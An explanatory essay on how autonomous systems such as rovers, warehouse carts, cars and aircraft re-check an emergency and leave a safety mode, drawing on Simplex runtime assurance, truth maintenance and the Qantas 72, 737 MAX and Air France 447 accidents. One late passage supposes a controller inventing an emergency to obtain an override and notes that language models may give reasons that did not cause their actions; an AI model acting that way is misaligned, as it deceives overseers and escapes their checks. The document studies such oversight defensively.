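# How an Autonomous System Can Re-check an Emergency and End Its Own Safety Mode

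## What an emergency declaration does, and why ending it is a separate decision

An emergency declaration is an autonomous system's recorded judgement that a hazard justifies departing from normal behaviour. The declaration switches on a different set of behaviours, called a safety mode. Robots, aircraft, cars, medical pumps and factory controllers all have such modes. Most research on them concerns how to switch them on, with much less on how the system should switch them off.

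*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example of the problem. It models a ground rover, a disk 20 centimetres across, that drives through a field of obstacles towards a target at up to 0.8 metres per second. Thirty-two sensors around its rim measure the distance to obstacles ahead and to the sides, and a neural network steers. If the network's next command would leave the rover unable to stop in time, a much simpler program takes over and brakes as hard as it can. This leaves the rover undamaged but stopped short of its target, and something must decide when it may move again. The braking rule alone cannot settle this. Under that rule, a rover at rest 21 centimetres from a wall is already safe because its braking distance is zero, even though the wall is still there and the network that drove towards it would be steering again.

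### Restrictive modes and permissive overrides

The rover's braking is a restrictive mode, a safety mode that removes abilities. Common forms include stopping, slowing down and shedding load. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro, 2021) describes a car with autonomous, manual and emergency modes. In emergency mode, the car stops immediately.

A permissive override does the reverse: it allows actions that the system's rules normally forbid. An automated car that crosses a solid lane line to avoid a crash is using one. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter comes close to this type. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, recount a flight of May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000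 in less than ten seconds. The software took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In ordinary flight such a system lets the pilot's commands through unchanged, and few people would want software that overrules a healthy pilot at a safe height. (Seen from the pilot's seat the same event is a restriction, so the label depends on whose powers one is counting.)

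The difference between a restrictive mode and a permissive override matters most when the evidence becomes unclear. Suppose a rover has stopped for an obstacle, and its sensors start to disagree about whether the obstacle is still there. The rover has reason to stay put, because waiting only loses some time, while driving on could wreck it. Now suppose a car has swerved over a lane line to avoid an object and then loses track of the object. Only that object justified crossing the line, so the car no longer has good grounds to stay on the wrong side of the road. When the grounds for an emergency mode are uncertain, the system should therefore choose the behaviour with fewer powers, which means ending a permissive override but usually continuing a restrictive mode.

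Neither rule is quite as simple in practice. A car halfway into the oncoming lane cannot simply drop its permission, because it needs a safe path back, and that path may also cross the line. The word "usually" is there because some restrictive modes become dangerous if they last, as when a car has stopped in the fast lane of a motorway.

### Premature exit and overstay

A system can make two errors in ending a safety mode. Premature exit means ending the mode while the hazard persists, and overstay means keeping it on after the hazard has gone or when there never was one. For example, if a faulty kettle trips a household circuit breaker, resetting the breaker with the kettle still plugged in is a premature exit and risks a fire. If the owner throws the kettle away but leaves the breaker off for the weekend, that is an overstay, and the food in the freezer spoils.

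A permissive override carries different risks. Ending it too early steers the car back into the thing it was avoiding, and ending it too late leaves the car facing oncoming traffic. Ending it late can kill as readily as ending it early, which is another reason for overrides to expire unless the system renews them based on fresh evidence.

The second case that Phan and colleagues studied, an artificial pancreas, suggests that staying too long in a restrictive mode can cause harm as well as reduce performance. The device doses insulin automatically for people with type 1 diabetes and should keep blood glucose between 4 and 11 millimoles per litre. It cannot reverse an excessive dose, so its most extreme safety measure is to turn the pump off. If dosing resumes while glucose is still falling, the patient may suffer hypoglycaemia, with severe consequences for health. If the pump stays off too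 long, glucose rises above the upper limit. But the formal definition of danger in this case study covers only the lower limit, so a pump that never restarted would satisfy the safety condition while the patient became ill. A proof that a safety mode is safe covers only the harms included in its definition of danger, and the harms of staying in the mode too long are easy to omit.

A system can also spend a lot of time in safety mode. In 10,000 runs of the rover on a course a few metres wide, the simple program took control in 456 and held it for a total of 70,974 time steps, or about 156 steps (16 seconds) per affected run.

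### The Simplex architecture

Much of the engineering work on these switches descends from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. Its original purpose, described in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995), was to let factories and defence systems upgrade their software without shutting down. The paper gives the example of a line manager who refused a process improvement that had already worked in a pilot plant, because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. The usual protection, several identical computers that vote, does not make upgrades safe. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the rest outvote them and the upgrade has no effect, but if they upgrade the majority and the new code has a bug, the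 system fails.

Simplex instead pairs two deliberately different controllers. The main controller is capable but unproven. The fallback controller is simpler, and engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe. A decision module monitors the system and chooses which controller is in charge. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrates the arrangement on a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. The Boeing 777 uses a similar, better-known design. According to Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the aircraft's normal controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747 that have over 25 years of service. While the normal controller is in charge, the aircraft should stay within the limits that the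 secondary one can handle.

The decision module works out where the main controller's command would take the system, and accepts the command if the fallback controller could handle that state. It does not try to judge whether the command is correct, because a steering command often can't be checked that way before it is used. Sha contrasts this with sorting a list, where a short program can check the answer before anyone uses it.

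The set of states from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe is the recoverable region. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed but cannot avoid doing so. For the rover the region has a simple formula. With *d* as the shortest sensor reading, *v* as the speed and *a* as the maximum deceleration, the rover is recoverable when

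*d* ≥ 0.2 m + *v*²/(2*a*) + 0.01 m.

The 0.2 metres is the clearance the rover must keep, the middle term is its braking distance, and the last centimetre allows for an obstacle that juts into the gap between two sensors. With *a* at 1.6 metres per second squared, a rover at full speed needs 0.41 metres and one at half speed needs 0.26 metres.

The system has to switch to its fallback controller at the edge of the recoverable region. A popular rule instead lets the main controller continue until its predicted path meets an unsafe state. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) use counterexamples to show that this rule can switch too late, when inertia and delay mean the fallback controller can no longer avoid the unsafe state. Switching at the edge of the recoverable region is safe, but it sometimes removes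 a main controller that would have done no harm. Some emergency declarations are therefore false alarms by design, and the system has to undo them by exiting safety mode.

The original architecture, however, had no automatic exit. Phan and colleagues report that once the main controller had produced an unrecoverable command, it stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it by hand. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the main controller. Manual re-enabling was reasonable for upgrades, because a bug in newly installed code does not go away while the machine waits. But an emergency caused by an obstacle can pass, since the obstacle may move away or the rover may drive round it.

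The one-way switch nevertheless persisted in robots and cars. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots, criticized existing techniques for lacking a principled and safe way to switch back to the main controller. Their own drone switches back only after reaching a "safer" region inside the safe one. Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Simplex*, still found that most decision logic switched in one direction only. Designs that allow a return set a separate condition for it. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) models one condition for interrupting the main controller and another for restarting it, and the robot in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) switches back once it is "safe and stable". The designer must still decide what those words require in a given machine,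 and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that the switching rule needs a new design for each use case.

### Why entry and exit need different methods

The system has to enter safety mode quickly. The F-16 lost more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds, and the rover's decision module has a tenth of a second between commands. A test that must finish in that time can predict only a short way ahead, and it can be crude as long as it errs towards caution. A needless stop reduces performance somewhat, but a good exit from safety mode can recover most of the loss.

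A system usually has more time to decide whether to leave its safety mode than whether to enter it, because the fallback controller keeps it safe in the meantime. Luo and colleagues use this difference in their method for automated cars. To decide whether to enter the safety mode, their system uses a neural network, trained on past simulated driving, to estimate the likelihood of a collision and the average speed under each controller. It then picks the controller with the better immediate score. To decide whether to leave, it runs a tree search, which simulates many possible futures, including changes in weather and traffic and sensor failures, and compares the long-run results of staying and returning. If conditions change during the search, the system starts again from the new state. The method penalizes frequent switching only when deciding whether to leave, since a penalty on entry could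 keep a car out of its safety mode when it needed it. Luo and colleagues report fewer collisions and higher performance than competing methods in the CARLA driving simulator, but they did not test the method on real roads.

The system has more time to compute when deciding whether to leave safety mode than when deciding whether to enter it, but it also has new evidence that part of itself may be faulty. Before the emergency, it could assume that the main controller was working properly. Now it has to account for the emergency, whose cause may lie in the outside world, the controller or the sensors.

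If the controller caused the emergency, returning control to it without repairing it risks another one. Phan and colleagues therefore keep training the rover's neural network while the simple program drives, and penalise the commands that would have triggered the switch. Driving alone from 1,000 random starting points, the original network set off the braking condition in 100 runs, and the retrained one in 8. But this method assumes that the rover has accurate information about its surroundings. Retraining the network does not repair a faulty sensor, and a sensor that caused the alarm by reporting a nonexistent obstacle may later miss a real one.

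The two groups differ on how much depends on the exit test, which must succeed before the main controller gets control back. Phan and colleagues state that the choice of exit test does not affect safety, because the entry test is always running. They require that the entry test not be triggered at the moment of return, and if the main controller errs again a second later, the decision module takes over again. On this view, a hasty return leads only to repeated switching back and forth, which they prevent with a wider margin. The rover's network regains control at 0.81 metres from the nearest obstacle, about twice the distance at which it would lose control at full speed. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, do much the same for groups of robots by checking one time step ahead on entry and several on exit. Luo and colleagues,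 by contrast, warn that a short-sighted return could harm the system and the people around it.

The first argument holds if the sensors are right, the model of the machine is right, and the fallback controller can always take over in time. An emergency is often evidence that one of these assumptions is false. In those cases, the entry test is no longer a dependable backup, and the exit test has to provide some of the protection. The argument also doesn't cover a permissive override that stays on after the reasons for it have ended, because the danger then comes from the safety mode itself.

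The end of an emergency raises two questions, and answering one does not answer the other. The first is whether the hazard is gone. This requires re-verification, a fresh test of whether the grounds for the declaration still hold. Only then can revocation follow, which withdraws the declaration and everything that rested on it. The second question is whether it is safe to hand control back now. It can be safe with the hazard still in place, if the rover has turned away from the wall and has open ground ahead. The network may also still be unfit to drive after the wall is gone. The machine does not always settle these questions by itself. Industrial plants commonly hold a process in its safe state after a shutdown until a person resets it, but there are exceptions. Kenexis, a process-safety consultancy, describes an Ohio ice storm that froze every manual reset in place, and accepts that an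 automatic reset is sometimes less hazardous.

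## Recording the declaration so that it can be checked later

To test later whether an emergency is still going on, the system has to store its reasons for declaring one. If the controller only changes a mode variable from "normal" to "safe", it has no recorded reasons to re-check.

Suppose a driverless cart is moving down a warehouse aisle at 1.5 metres per second when its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, detects something ahead. The cart brakes to a halt. Its record of the declaration might look like this:

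| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | An object blocks aisle 6 |
| Trigger | Lidar distance under 2.0 m at 14:02:07 |
| Readings | Lidar 1.9 m; speed 1.5 m/s; camera image unusable because of glare |
| Assumptions | The lidar works (last self-test 13:55); the cart is in aisle 6 |
| Software | Obstacle detector, version 4.2 |
| Mode | Forbids driving and lifting; allows sensing, radio and the horn |
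| Would show the claim to be false | Lidar and camera both show a clear aisle for 3 seconds |
| Would remove support for the claim | The lidar fails a self-test |
| Review | Every 10 seconds |
| Expiry | 14:04:07; the cart stays stopped and calls an operator |

The readings are worth recording along with the trigger, because the trigger shows only that a distance fell below a limit. The original distance is needed to tell a real object from a fixed false reading produced by a faulty lidar. If the lidar first read 1.9 metres and the cart then rolled 0.75 metres while slowing to a stop at 1.5 metres per second squared, a real object should now be about 1.15 metres away, but the faulty lidar would still show 1.9 metres.

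The distinction between the two rows on contrary evidence comes from safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such arguments about autonomous systems for the British defence laboratory Dstl. They use the term "defeater" for a reason why a claim might not be supported. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is only a reason to doubt it. A clear view from both sensors rebuts the claim that an object blocks the aisle. A failed self-test undercuts it, because the cart can no longer reliably detect whether the aisle is clear. If the system treated the failed self-test as an all-clear too, the cart would drive off while an object might still be in its way.

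The row on the mode matters most for a permissive override. Revoking the override requires finding every permission that the declaration granted, and a permission missing from the record may remain in force after the reason for it no longer applies.

### Withdrawing a belief when its support fails

Other conclusions soon depend on a declaration. The warehouse's fleet server, which assigns routes, may list the aisle as blocked and send other carts elsewhere. If the lidar reading turns out to be wrong, the system should withdraw everything that depended on it and leave the rest unchanged.

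Truth maintenance is a method for doing this. *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (Doyle, 1978) presented it as a part of a problem-solving program that collects deductions otherwise scattered through the code, and Doyle published a fuller account in 1979. As de Kleer (1986) summarizes it in *An Assumption-based TMS*, the program represents each belief by a node, which is "in" if believed and "out" if not. A node is in if it has at least one valid justification. Each justification has an in-list and an out-list, and it is valid when every node on the in-list is in and every node on the out-list is out. The out-list lets the program hold beliefs by default, such as that a reading is correct unless there is evidence that the sensor is faulty.

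The cart's reasoning needs six nodes:

| Node | Justification | Before the self-test | After the self-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The lidar reported an object | Observation | in | in |
| 2. The lidar is faulty | None at first; later, a failed self-test | out | in |
| 3. The camera shows an object | None, because of glare | out | out |
| 4. An object blocks the aisle | Node 1 in and node 2 out; or node 3 in | in | out |
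| 5. The emergency declaration stands | Node 4 in | in | out |
| 6. The server lists the aisle as blocked | Node 5 in | in | out |

When the lidar fails its self-test, the program adds a justification for node 2, which becomes in. Node 4 relied on node 2 being out, so its justification is no longer valid. The program finds another that depends on the camera, but the glare has kept node 3 out, so node 4 goes out, followed by nodes 5 and 6. Node 1 stays in because the lidar did report an object, though wrongly. If the glare had cleared and the camera had shown an object, node 4 would have kept a valid justification and the declaration would have stood.

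This withdrawal is dangerous if the system reads "out" as "false". As de Kleer points out, lack of belief in a statement differs from belief in its negation. Node 4 is out because the cart has no good evidence either way. If the rule for driving has node 4 on its out-list ("drive unless an object blocks the aisle"), the cart will set off at the moment it discovers that its lidar is broken. The rule should instead have "the aisle is clear" on its in-list. (A broken lidar is also grounds for a new declaration, with a different return condition, because waiting for an aisle to clear does not repair a sensor.)

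### How a declaration can support itself

Suppose an engineer adds another justification for node 4, which is valid whenever the server lists the aisle as blocked. Staff and other carts also report blockages to the server, but in this case the server lists the aisle only because of the cart's own declaration. After the lidar fails its self-test, nodes 4, 5 and 6 could all stay in, because the server's list supports the belief that the object is there, that belief supports the declaration, and the declaration supports the list. Each justification is valid when checked alone, but the cart may be waiting because of an object that was never there.

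Doyle's system, as de Kleer describes it, rules out such circles by requiring well-founded support, which means that a belief's chain of justifications must start from something other than the belief's own consequences. One way to enforce this is to mark nodes 4, 5 and 6 as undecided when node 2 changes, and to bring a node back in only if its justification rests on nodes already settled. None of the three qualifies, so all three go out.

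However, the program can detect circular support only if it has a record of every link. The server's list reaches the cart as a radio message, and software that stores the message as a new observation loses the record of its source. Node 6 then looks like independent confirmation. Each message should therefore carry an identifier for the declaration it is based on, so that the cart can discard circular support.

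Some circular evidence comes from the physical effects of the safety mode, which carry no identifier. Suppose an overloaded web server refuses some requests to reduce its load. If its monitor counts refused requests as errors, the error rate stays high after the overload has passed, so the server keeps refusing requests. To avoid this, the record should list the side effects designers expect from the mode, and the re-verification test should exclude them as evidence.

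### Keeping rival assumptions side by side

A conventional truth maintenance system holds one consistent set of beliefs at a time, which is awkward when sensors disagree. Suppose the glare clears before any self-test, and the camera shows an empty aisle while the lidar still reports an object. The program has to choose which sensor to treat as unreliable before it can reason further.

De Kleer's assumption-based version avoids this choice. It labels each belief with the smallest sets of assumptions from which the belief follows. Let *L* stand for the assumption that the lidar works and *C* for the assumption that the camera works. "An object blocks the aisle" then has the label {*L*}, and "the aisle is clear" has the label {*C*}. *L* and *C* together lead to a contradiction, so the program records {*L*, *C*} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that cannot all be true. It can still draw conclusions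 from *L* and *C* separately. If the lidar then fails its self-test, {*L*} becomes a nogood too. "An object blocks the aisle" loses its only support, while "the aisle is clear" still holds under {*C*}.

With this arrangement, the program can tell whether a belief holds under a given set of assumptions just by checking whether that set contains one of the sets in the belief's label. It can therefore work out what would follow if the lidar were wrong, without first giving up the declaration. De Kleer reports that switching assumptions temporarily is difficult in the older kind of system, because the only direct way to do it is to introduce a contradiction, which the program cannot later remove.

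The labels also help to choose the next test. De Kleer was partly motivated by troubleshooting electronic circuits, where each assumption is that a particular component works. A contradiction means that at least one of the components involved is broken, and the best next measurement is the one that gives the most information about the unverified assumptions. For the cart, a self-test of the lidar is more useful than another scan from it.

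The drawback is that *n* assumptions can form up to 2*ⁿ* sets, so 10 assumptions can give 1,024 sets and 30 can give over a billion. The program does not have to list them all, but its labels can still grow large. De Kleer says his method suits problems where one wants all the solutions, while conventional systems suit problems where one solution is enough. A cart with two or three doubtful sensors is a small enough problem for either method. Both methods come from problem-solving programs, so using them for emergency declarations would need separate tests.

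### Watching only the facts that mattered

Truth maintenance updates beliefs when new information arrives, but it does not determine what the system should check. Checking every fact would take too many resources, and most facts, such as the cart's next delivery, have no bearing on the emergency.

Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998), in *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, addressed this problem for planning programs. Planning a large military operation can take days, and the world may change in the meantime. Their program stores the reasons for each planning decision and monitors only the facts those reasons depend on. When one of these facts changes, the program evaluates whether to add steps to the plan, cut steps that are no longer needed, or switch to another plan. They built this into an existing planner, Prodigy, and report experiments showing that it is feasible.

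Their program also monitors facts about the plans it rejected. In one example, the planner chose to land a helicopter in Pittsburgh only because the weather in Washington was bad. Clear skies in Washington would then be a reason to change the plan, as would fog in Pittsburgh. Similarly, the warehouse cart might have stopped, instead of driving round the object, because another cart was in the way. Once the other cart has left, the first one may be able to go round, even though the object is still there. A record of only the evidence for the hazard would not show this, so the record should also include the reasons for rejecting milder responses.

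Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox (2019), in *Explanation-based Goal Monitors for Autonomous Agents*, apply monitoring to a case closer to an emergency. They assume the system adopted its goal because an observation conflicted with its expectations. Their method generates possible explanations for the conflict and derives the monitors from them. For example, if the cart's best explanation is that a box fell off a shelf, it should watch for someone picking the box up.

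When a monitored fact changes, the system should normally re-verify the emergency before deciding whether to revoke the declaration. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* gives two reasons not to change a plan as soon as a condition fails. The failure may be temporary, as when a traffic jam blocks a road that the traveller will not reach for several hours, and monitoring itself uses resources. In an emergency, the system could make the opposite mistake of believing that a hazard has gone when it has not. If the lidar loses the object for a single scan, the cart should look again before it moves. Veloso and colleagues also separate detecting a change from deciding whether to act on it, although they were still developing methods for that decision.

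Rationale-based monitoring does not check for hazards that played no part in the original decision. For example, the cart's record may not include a person who steps into the aisle behind the object. The system must therefore keep running its ordinary test for entering safety mode while it checks whether to leave that mode.

### What should happen when the record expires

If a sensor stops reporting or the monitoring program hangs, the system detects no change and the declaration could stay in force indefinitely. An expiry time limits this risk. If that time passes without fresh evidence, the system can let the mode lapse, continue it, or escalate by passing the decision to a person or to another system with more authority.

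A permissive override should expire automatically, much like the leases Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed in 1989 for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. The server gives a computer certain rights over a file for a limited time, and the computer has to renew the lease to keep them. If the computer crashes or the network fails, the rights expire without the server having to contact it.

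A car could hold its permission to cross a lane line in the same way. Suppose the permission lasts two seconds and the car can renew it only by detecting the obstacle again. If the car loses track of the obstacle while travelling at 15 metres per second, it will travel at most 30 metres before the permission ends, even if a message cancelling the permission never arrives. The car should then have a narrower permission that covers only the safe path back to its lane.

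Each renewal has to use readings taken since the last one, or a single old reading could renew the override forever. The timer should run outside the controller using the override, because a controller that hangs may stop its own timer too. A short lease limits how long a car can spend on the wrong side of the road without good reason, but a few missed readings could end a justified override mid-manoeuvre.

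A restrictive mode should not lapse. If the cart lost all its sensors after stopping, a lapse would send it down the aisle two minutes later, unable to detect what was ahead. Continuing the mode is safer, but a cart that does nothing else may sit in aisle 6 all weekend before anyone notices. It should therefore stay stopped and escalate. Where stopping is itself harmful, as in the fast lane of a motorway, the system should escalate sooner and have a fallback if nobody answers, such as driving slowly to the hard shoulder.

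Both defaults withdraw a permission when evidence runs out. A designer can build this in by attaching the lease to the permission instead of the mode. The car then holds a lease on crossing the line, and the cart holds one on driving. The cart gives up its lease when it stops, so the expiry of its emergency record triggers a new check but does not allow it to move.

In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes a similar treatment of expired evidence, as part of a framework for deciding whether an AI system may operate. Each important claim about the system has one of four statuses: supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. The evidence for a claim has a review date, an optional expiry date, and a list of the components it depends on. If the evidence expires, the claim returns to "unresolved", which the framework does not treat as safe. Permission to operate can't outlast the evidence behind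 it. If a car's override relied on a camera reading valid for two seconds and a lidar reading valid for half a second, the override could last only half a second.

An "unresolved" status is useful for an emergency declaration because it is distinct from both "the hazard is present" and "the hazard is gone". It also shows that a decision is needed. When evidence behind a permission becomes invalid, Srivastava's register marks the permission as needing review but does not make the decision.

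The framework also covers system changes made while a record is in force. Their effect depends on their size and on how much the evidence relied on the changed component. In an invented example, a customer-service agent can issue refunds. A major change to its language model invalidates the evidence that a safeguard stops excessive refunds, but does not affect a test that did not involve the model. If a record lists no dependencies, any change larger than a minor patch requires a new test, because nobody can show that the evidence is unaffected. This is a good reason for the cart's record to include its software version and assumptions.

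Srivastava designed the framework for deployment decisions, where reviews are weeks or months apart, so it would need adapting for emergencies that last seconds. He also states that nobody has tested it empirically and that it does not yet account for small changes that add up.

### Controllers that have no explicit reasons

All of this assumes that the system has reasons that can be recorded. A neural network that turns camera images into steering commands may have none that anyone can write down. Other systems may produce reasons that did not cause their actions, which is a particular concern with language models.

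The objection is weaker when a separate module declares the emergency. For example, Phan and colleagues' rover can record the speed and distance that made it brake, without having to interpret the network that was steering.

A declaration is harder to check when its trigger is learned, as in the system of Luo and colleagues, which uses a neural network to estimate the likelihood of a collision. The record can still hold the inputs, the version of the network, its score and the threshold. Engineers can test what the score depended on by removing or replacing one input at a time. If the score stays above the threshold without the lidar data, a later lidar fault does not remove the grounds for the declaration. These tests give better evidence of what influenced the network than an explanation written afterwards. But they cover only the changes the engineers tried, and unrealistic inputs can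 give misleading results.

For permissive overrides, a stronger solution is to make the permission depend on the record. A separate program grants the override only if the recorded evidence passes its checks, and withdraws it when the evidence fails. The controller's real reason for requesting the override then matters much less, because it cannot use the override without valid grounds. In R-BED, Srivastava similarly requires a mechanism outside the model to enforce any limit on the model's authority. The separate program still has to get its evidence from a source other than the controller, or the controller could obtain the permission by inventing an emergency.

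This answer works less well for restrictive modes, because a controller does not need permission to do nothing. If a learned controller has stopped for reasons missing from the record, it may stay stopped even after the system disproves every recorded reason.

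## Getting evidence that does not share the original fault

A system that re-checks an emergency with the same faulty sensor will usually reach the same wrong conclusion, because repeating a measurement averages out random errors but not an error that is the same every time. The warehouse cart with the stuck lidar can scan the aisle all afternoon without finding it clear, which is an overstay. A lidar that cannot detect glass causes the opposite error. If a cart stops because its bumper has touched a glass door, and then uses that lidar to check the way ahead, it will drive into the door again.

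Aviation has some of the best-documented cases, because flight recorders preserve many of the readings that the software acted on.

### Qantas flight 72 and the 1.2-second hold

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, twice pitched nose-down without any command from its pilots. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traces both events to a fault in one of three sensor units and to the rule by which the flight computers resumed using that unit's data.

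The data were measurements of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The A330's flight computers therefore push the nose down when they detect a high angle, and for a moment the pilots cannot overrule them. In effect, the computers treat a high angle as an emergency and switch on a safety mode that lasts a few seconds.

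Each of the three sensor units supplied a value for the angle, and the computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2. They also compared all three values 25 times a second. If one value differed from the middle one by more than a set amount for over a second, the computers ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. If the value from unit 1 or unit 2 differed by that much even briefly, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds instead of current readings.

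The weakness was in how the hold ended. After 1.2 seconds, the computers used the average of units 1 and 2 at that instant without first checking it against unit 3. For that one sample, they also suspended their usual limit on how fast the value could change.

A single short spike did no harm under this rule, because it was over before the hold ended. But a second spike could get through if it was present when the hold ended. Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down this way in simulation. The true angle was about 2.3 degrees and unit 1 was reporting 50.6, so the computers used an average of about 26 degrees and in response moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, by 10 degrees.

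| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:40:26 | Unit 1 begins to send false values |
| 04:40:28 | The autopilot disconnects and the captain flies by hand |
| 04:40:34 | First recorded false spike in the angle of attack |
| 04:42:27 | First pitch-down, to 8.4 degrees below level; the aircraft loses 690 feet in 23 seconds |
| 04:42:30 | Flight computer 2 has taken over from computer 1 after fault messages |
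| 04:44:31 | The crew resets flight computer 3 |
| 04:45:08 | Second pitch-down, to 3.5 degrees below level; the aircraft loses 400 feet |
| 05:32 | The aircraft lands at Learmonth, Western Australia |

The first pitch-down threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in into the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

Units 2 and 3 worked normally throughout the flight, so two correct readings were available to contradict the false one when the computers accepted it. The computers were already comparing the three units' readings 25 times a second. They began using unit 1 again because 1.2 seconds had passed, which was no evidence that the unit had recovered.

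Airbus set the timer to 1.2 seconds because it considered that the longest the aircraft could rely on a remembered value during a manoeuvre. The computers then had to take a current reading, since a longer hold would have created a different danger. Airbus had introduced the hold after a test flight of the related A340 in December 1991, when the two sensors on one side of the aircraft were temporarily wrong together and the software rejected the correct sensor on the other side. The safety assessment, simulations and tests of the redesigned rule did not reveal the gap. Airbus engineers knew that spikes occurred, but had seen very few on any one flight. The recorder on Qantas 72, which sampled the angle once a second, captured 42.

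Changing or restarting computers did not help either, because every computer used the same rule and received the same data from unit 1. By the second pitch-down, computer 2 had replaced computer 1, and the crew had restarted computer 3, as their display instructed.

ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* describes how Airbus redesigned the software. The new version removes the 1.2-second hold, adds checks on whether the three values agree, and monitors each value for oscillation. The oscillation monitor closes a second gap in the old software, whose one-second test restarted with every spike, so a unit could be wrong dozens of times without being wrong long enough to fail. If the new software finds a problem, it rejects that unit's air data for the rest of the flight, which has little downside while two good units remain.

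The ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours in which this flaw had caused a pitch-down. The accident is therefore weak evidence of how often such timers fail, but better evidence of how they fail. Airbus still had to infer the exact timing of the spikes from simulations, because the recorder sampled too slowly to capture it.

### MCAS and repeated activation on one sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX also had software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down at a high angle of attack. The original version took the angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor read far too high. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

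MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail. The pilots could interrupt and reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could activate again if the sensor still showed a high angle. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control.

MCAS re-checked the angle before each new activation, but it used the same broken sensor and so got the same result. The pilots could see that the aircraft was not about to stall, and their repeated commands in the opposite direction were a sign, independent of the sensor, that something was wrong with the reading. The software responded to those commands only by waiting five seconds.

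The US Federal Aviation Administration cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, with revised software. MCAS now compares both sensors, and if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, it stays off for the rest of the flight. It can activate only once when the angle is high, and cannot activate again until the angle falls. It is also limited so that the pilots can always counter it by pulling on the control column.

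Comparing the two sensors and limiting the software to one activation protect against different failures. The comparison detects one bad sensor, but it would miss a fault that made both sensors wrong by the same amount. In that case the software could still push the nose down, but only once, and by an amount the pilots could overcome.

With only two sensors, the software cannot determine which is correct when they disagree. It can still turn itself off, because the pilots can fly the aircraft safely without it. This follows the rule that a system should choose the behaviour that gives it fewer powers when its evidence is unclear. A system that needs the measurement to keep operating does not have that option, so it must determine which sensor is correct.

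### Air France 447 and the warning that fell silent

The flight software on Qantas 72 and the 737 MAX accepted false readings as true. On Air France flight 447, the software did nearly the reverse and discarded readings that showed a real hazard.

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed, on Air France Flight 447, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot flying pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. It fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a trade-press summary of the French investigation, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots never mentioned it.

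The stall warning then stopped, although the stall had become worse. The angle of attack was above 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The vanes that measure the angle need enough airflow to work, so the software prevented false warnings by treating their readings as invalid whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. But in a deep stall, the air meets the aircraft from so far below that the airspeed probes can register very little forward speed. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the software discarded the angle readings, which silenced the warning.

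The rule also reversed the meaning of the warning. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it raised the measured speed, which made the readings valid again and restarted the warning, while raising the nose stopped it. At least twice, the pilot reacted to the warning's return by pulling back. Every valid reading for the rest of the flight showed an angle of attack of at least 35 degrees, so the aircraft was also stalled while the warning was silent.

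The silence was probably not decisive. The crew had not responded to the earlier warning either, and by the time the captain returned from his rest, at about the time the warning first stopped, it was probably too late to recover. But the silence made the situation harder for him to understand.

The software had the same fault as a cart that drives off because its lidar has failed. A European certification rule, quoted on a pilots' forum by Owain Glyndwr and DozyWannabe (2012), requires a stall warning to continue until the angle of attack has fallen to about the value at which the warning started, so losing the data cannot end the warning.

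### How a safety mode can hide the evidence

On Air France 447, the hazard removed the evidence. A safety mode can also remove evidence, most simply by turning off the sensors the re-check needs. For example, a cart that shuts down its lidar to save power after stopping cannot detect that someone has cleared the aisle.

More often, the mode prevents the action that would have produced the evidence. Suppose the cart stopped because a wheel slipped on spilled oil. Slipping shows only when the wheel turns, so the cart gets no new evidence about the oil while it stands still, even if someone has mopped the floor. If its return condition is "the wheels have good grip", it will wait forever, which is an overstay, but if the condition is "no slip detected", it will drive off at once, which is a premature exit.

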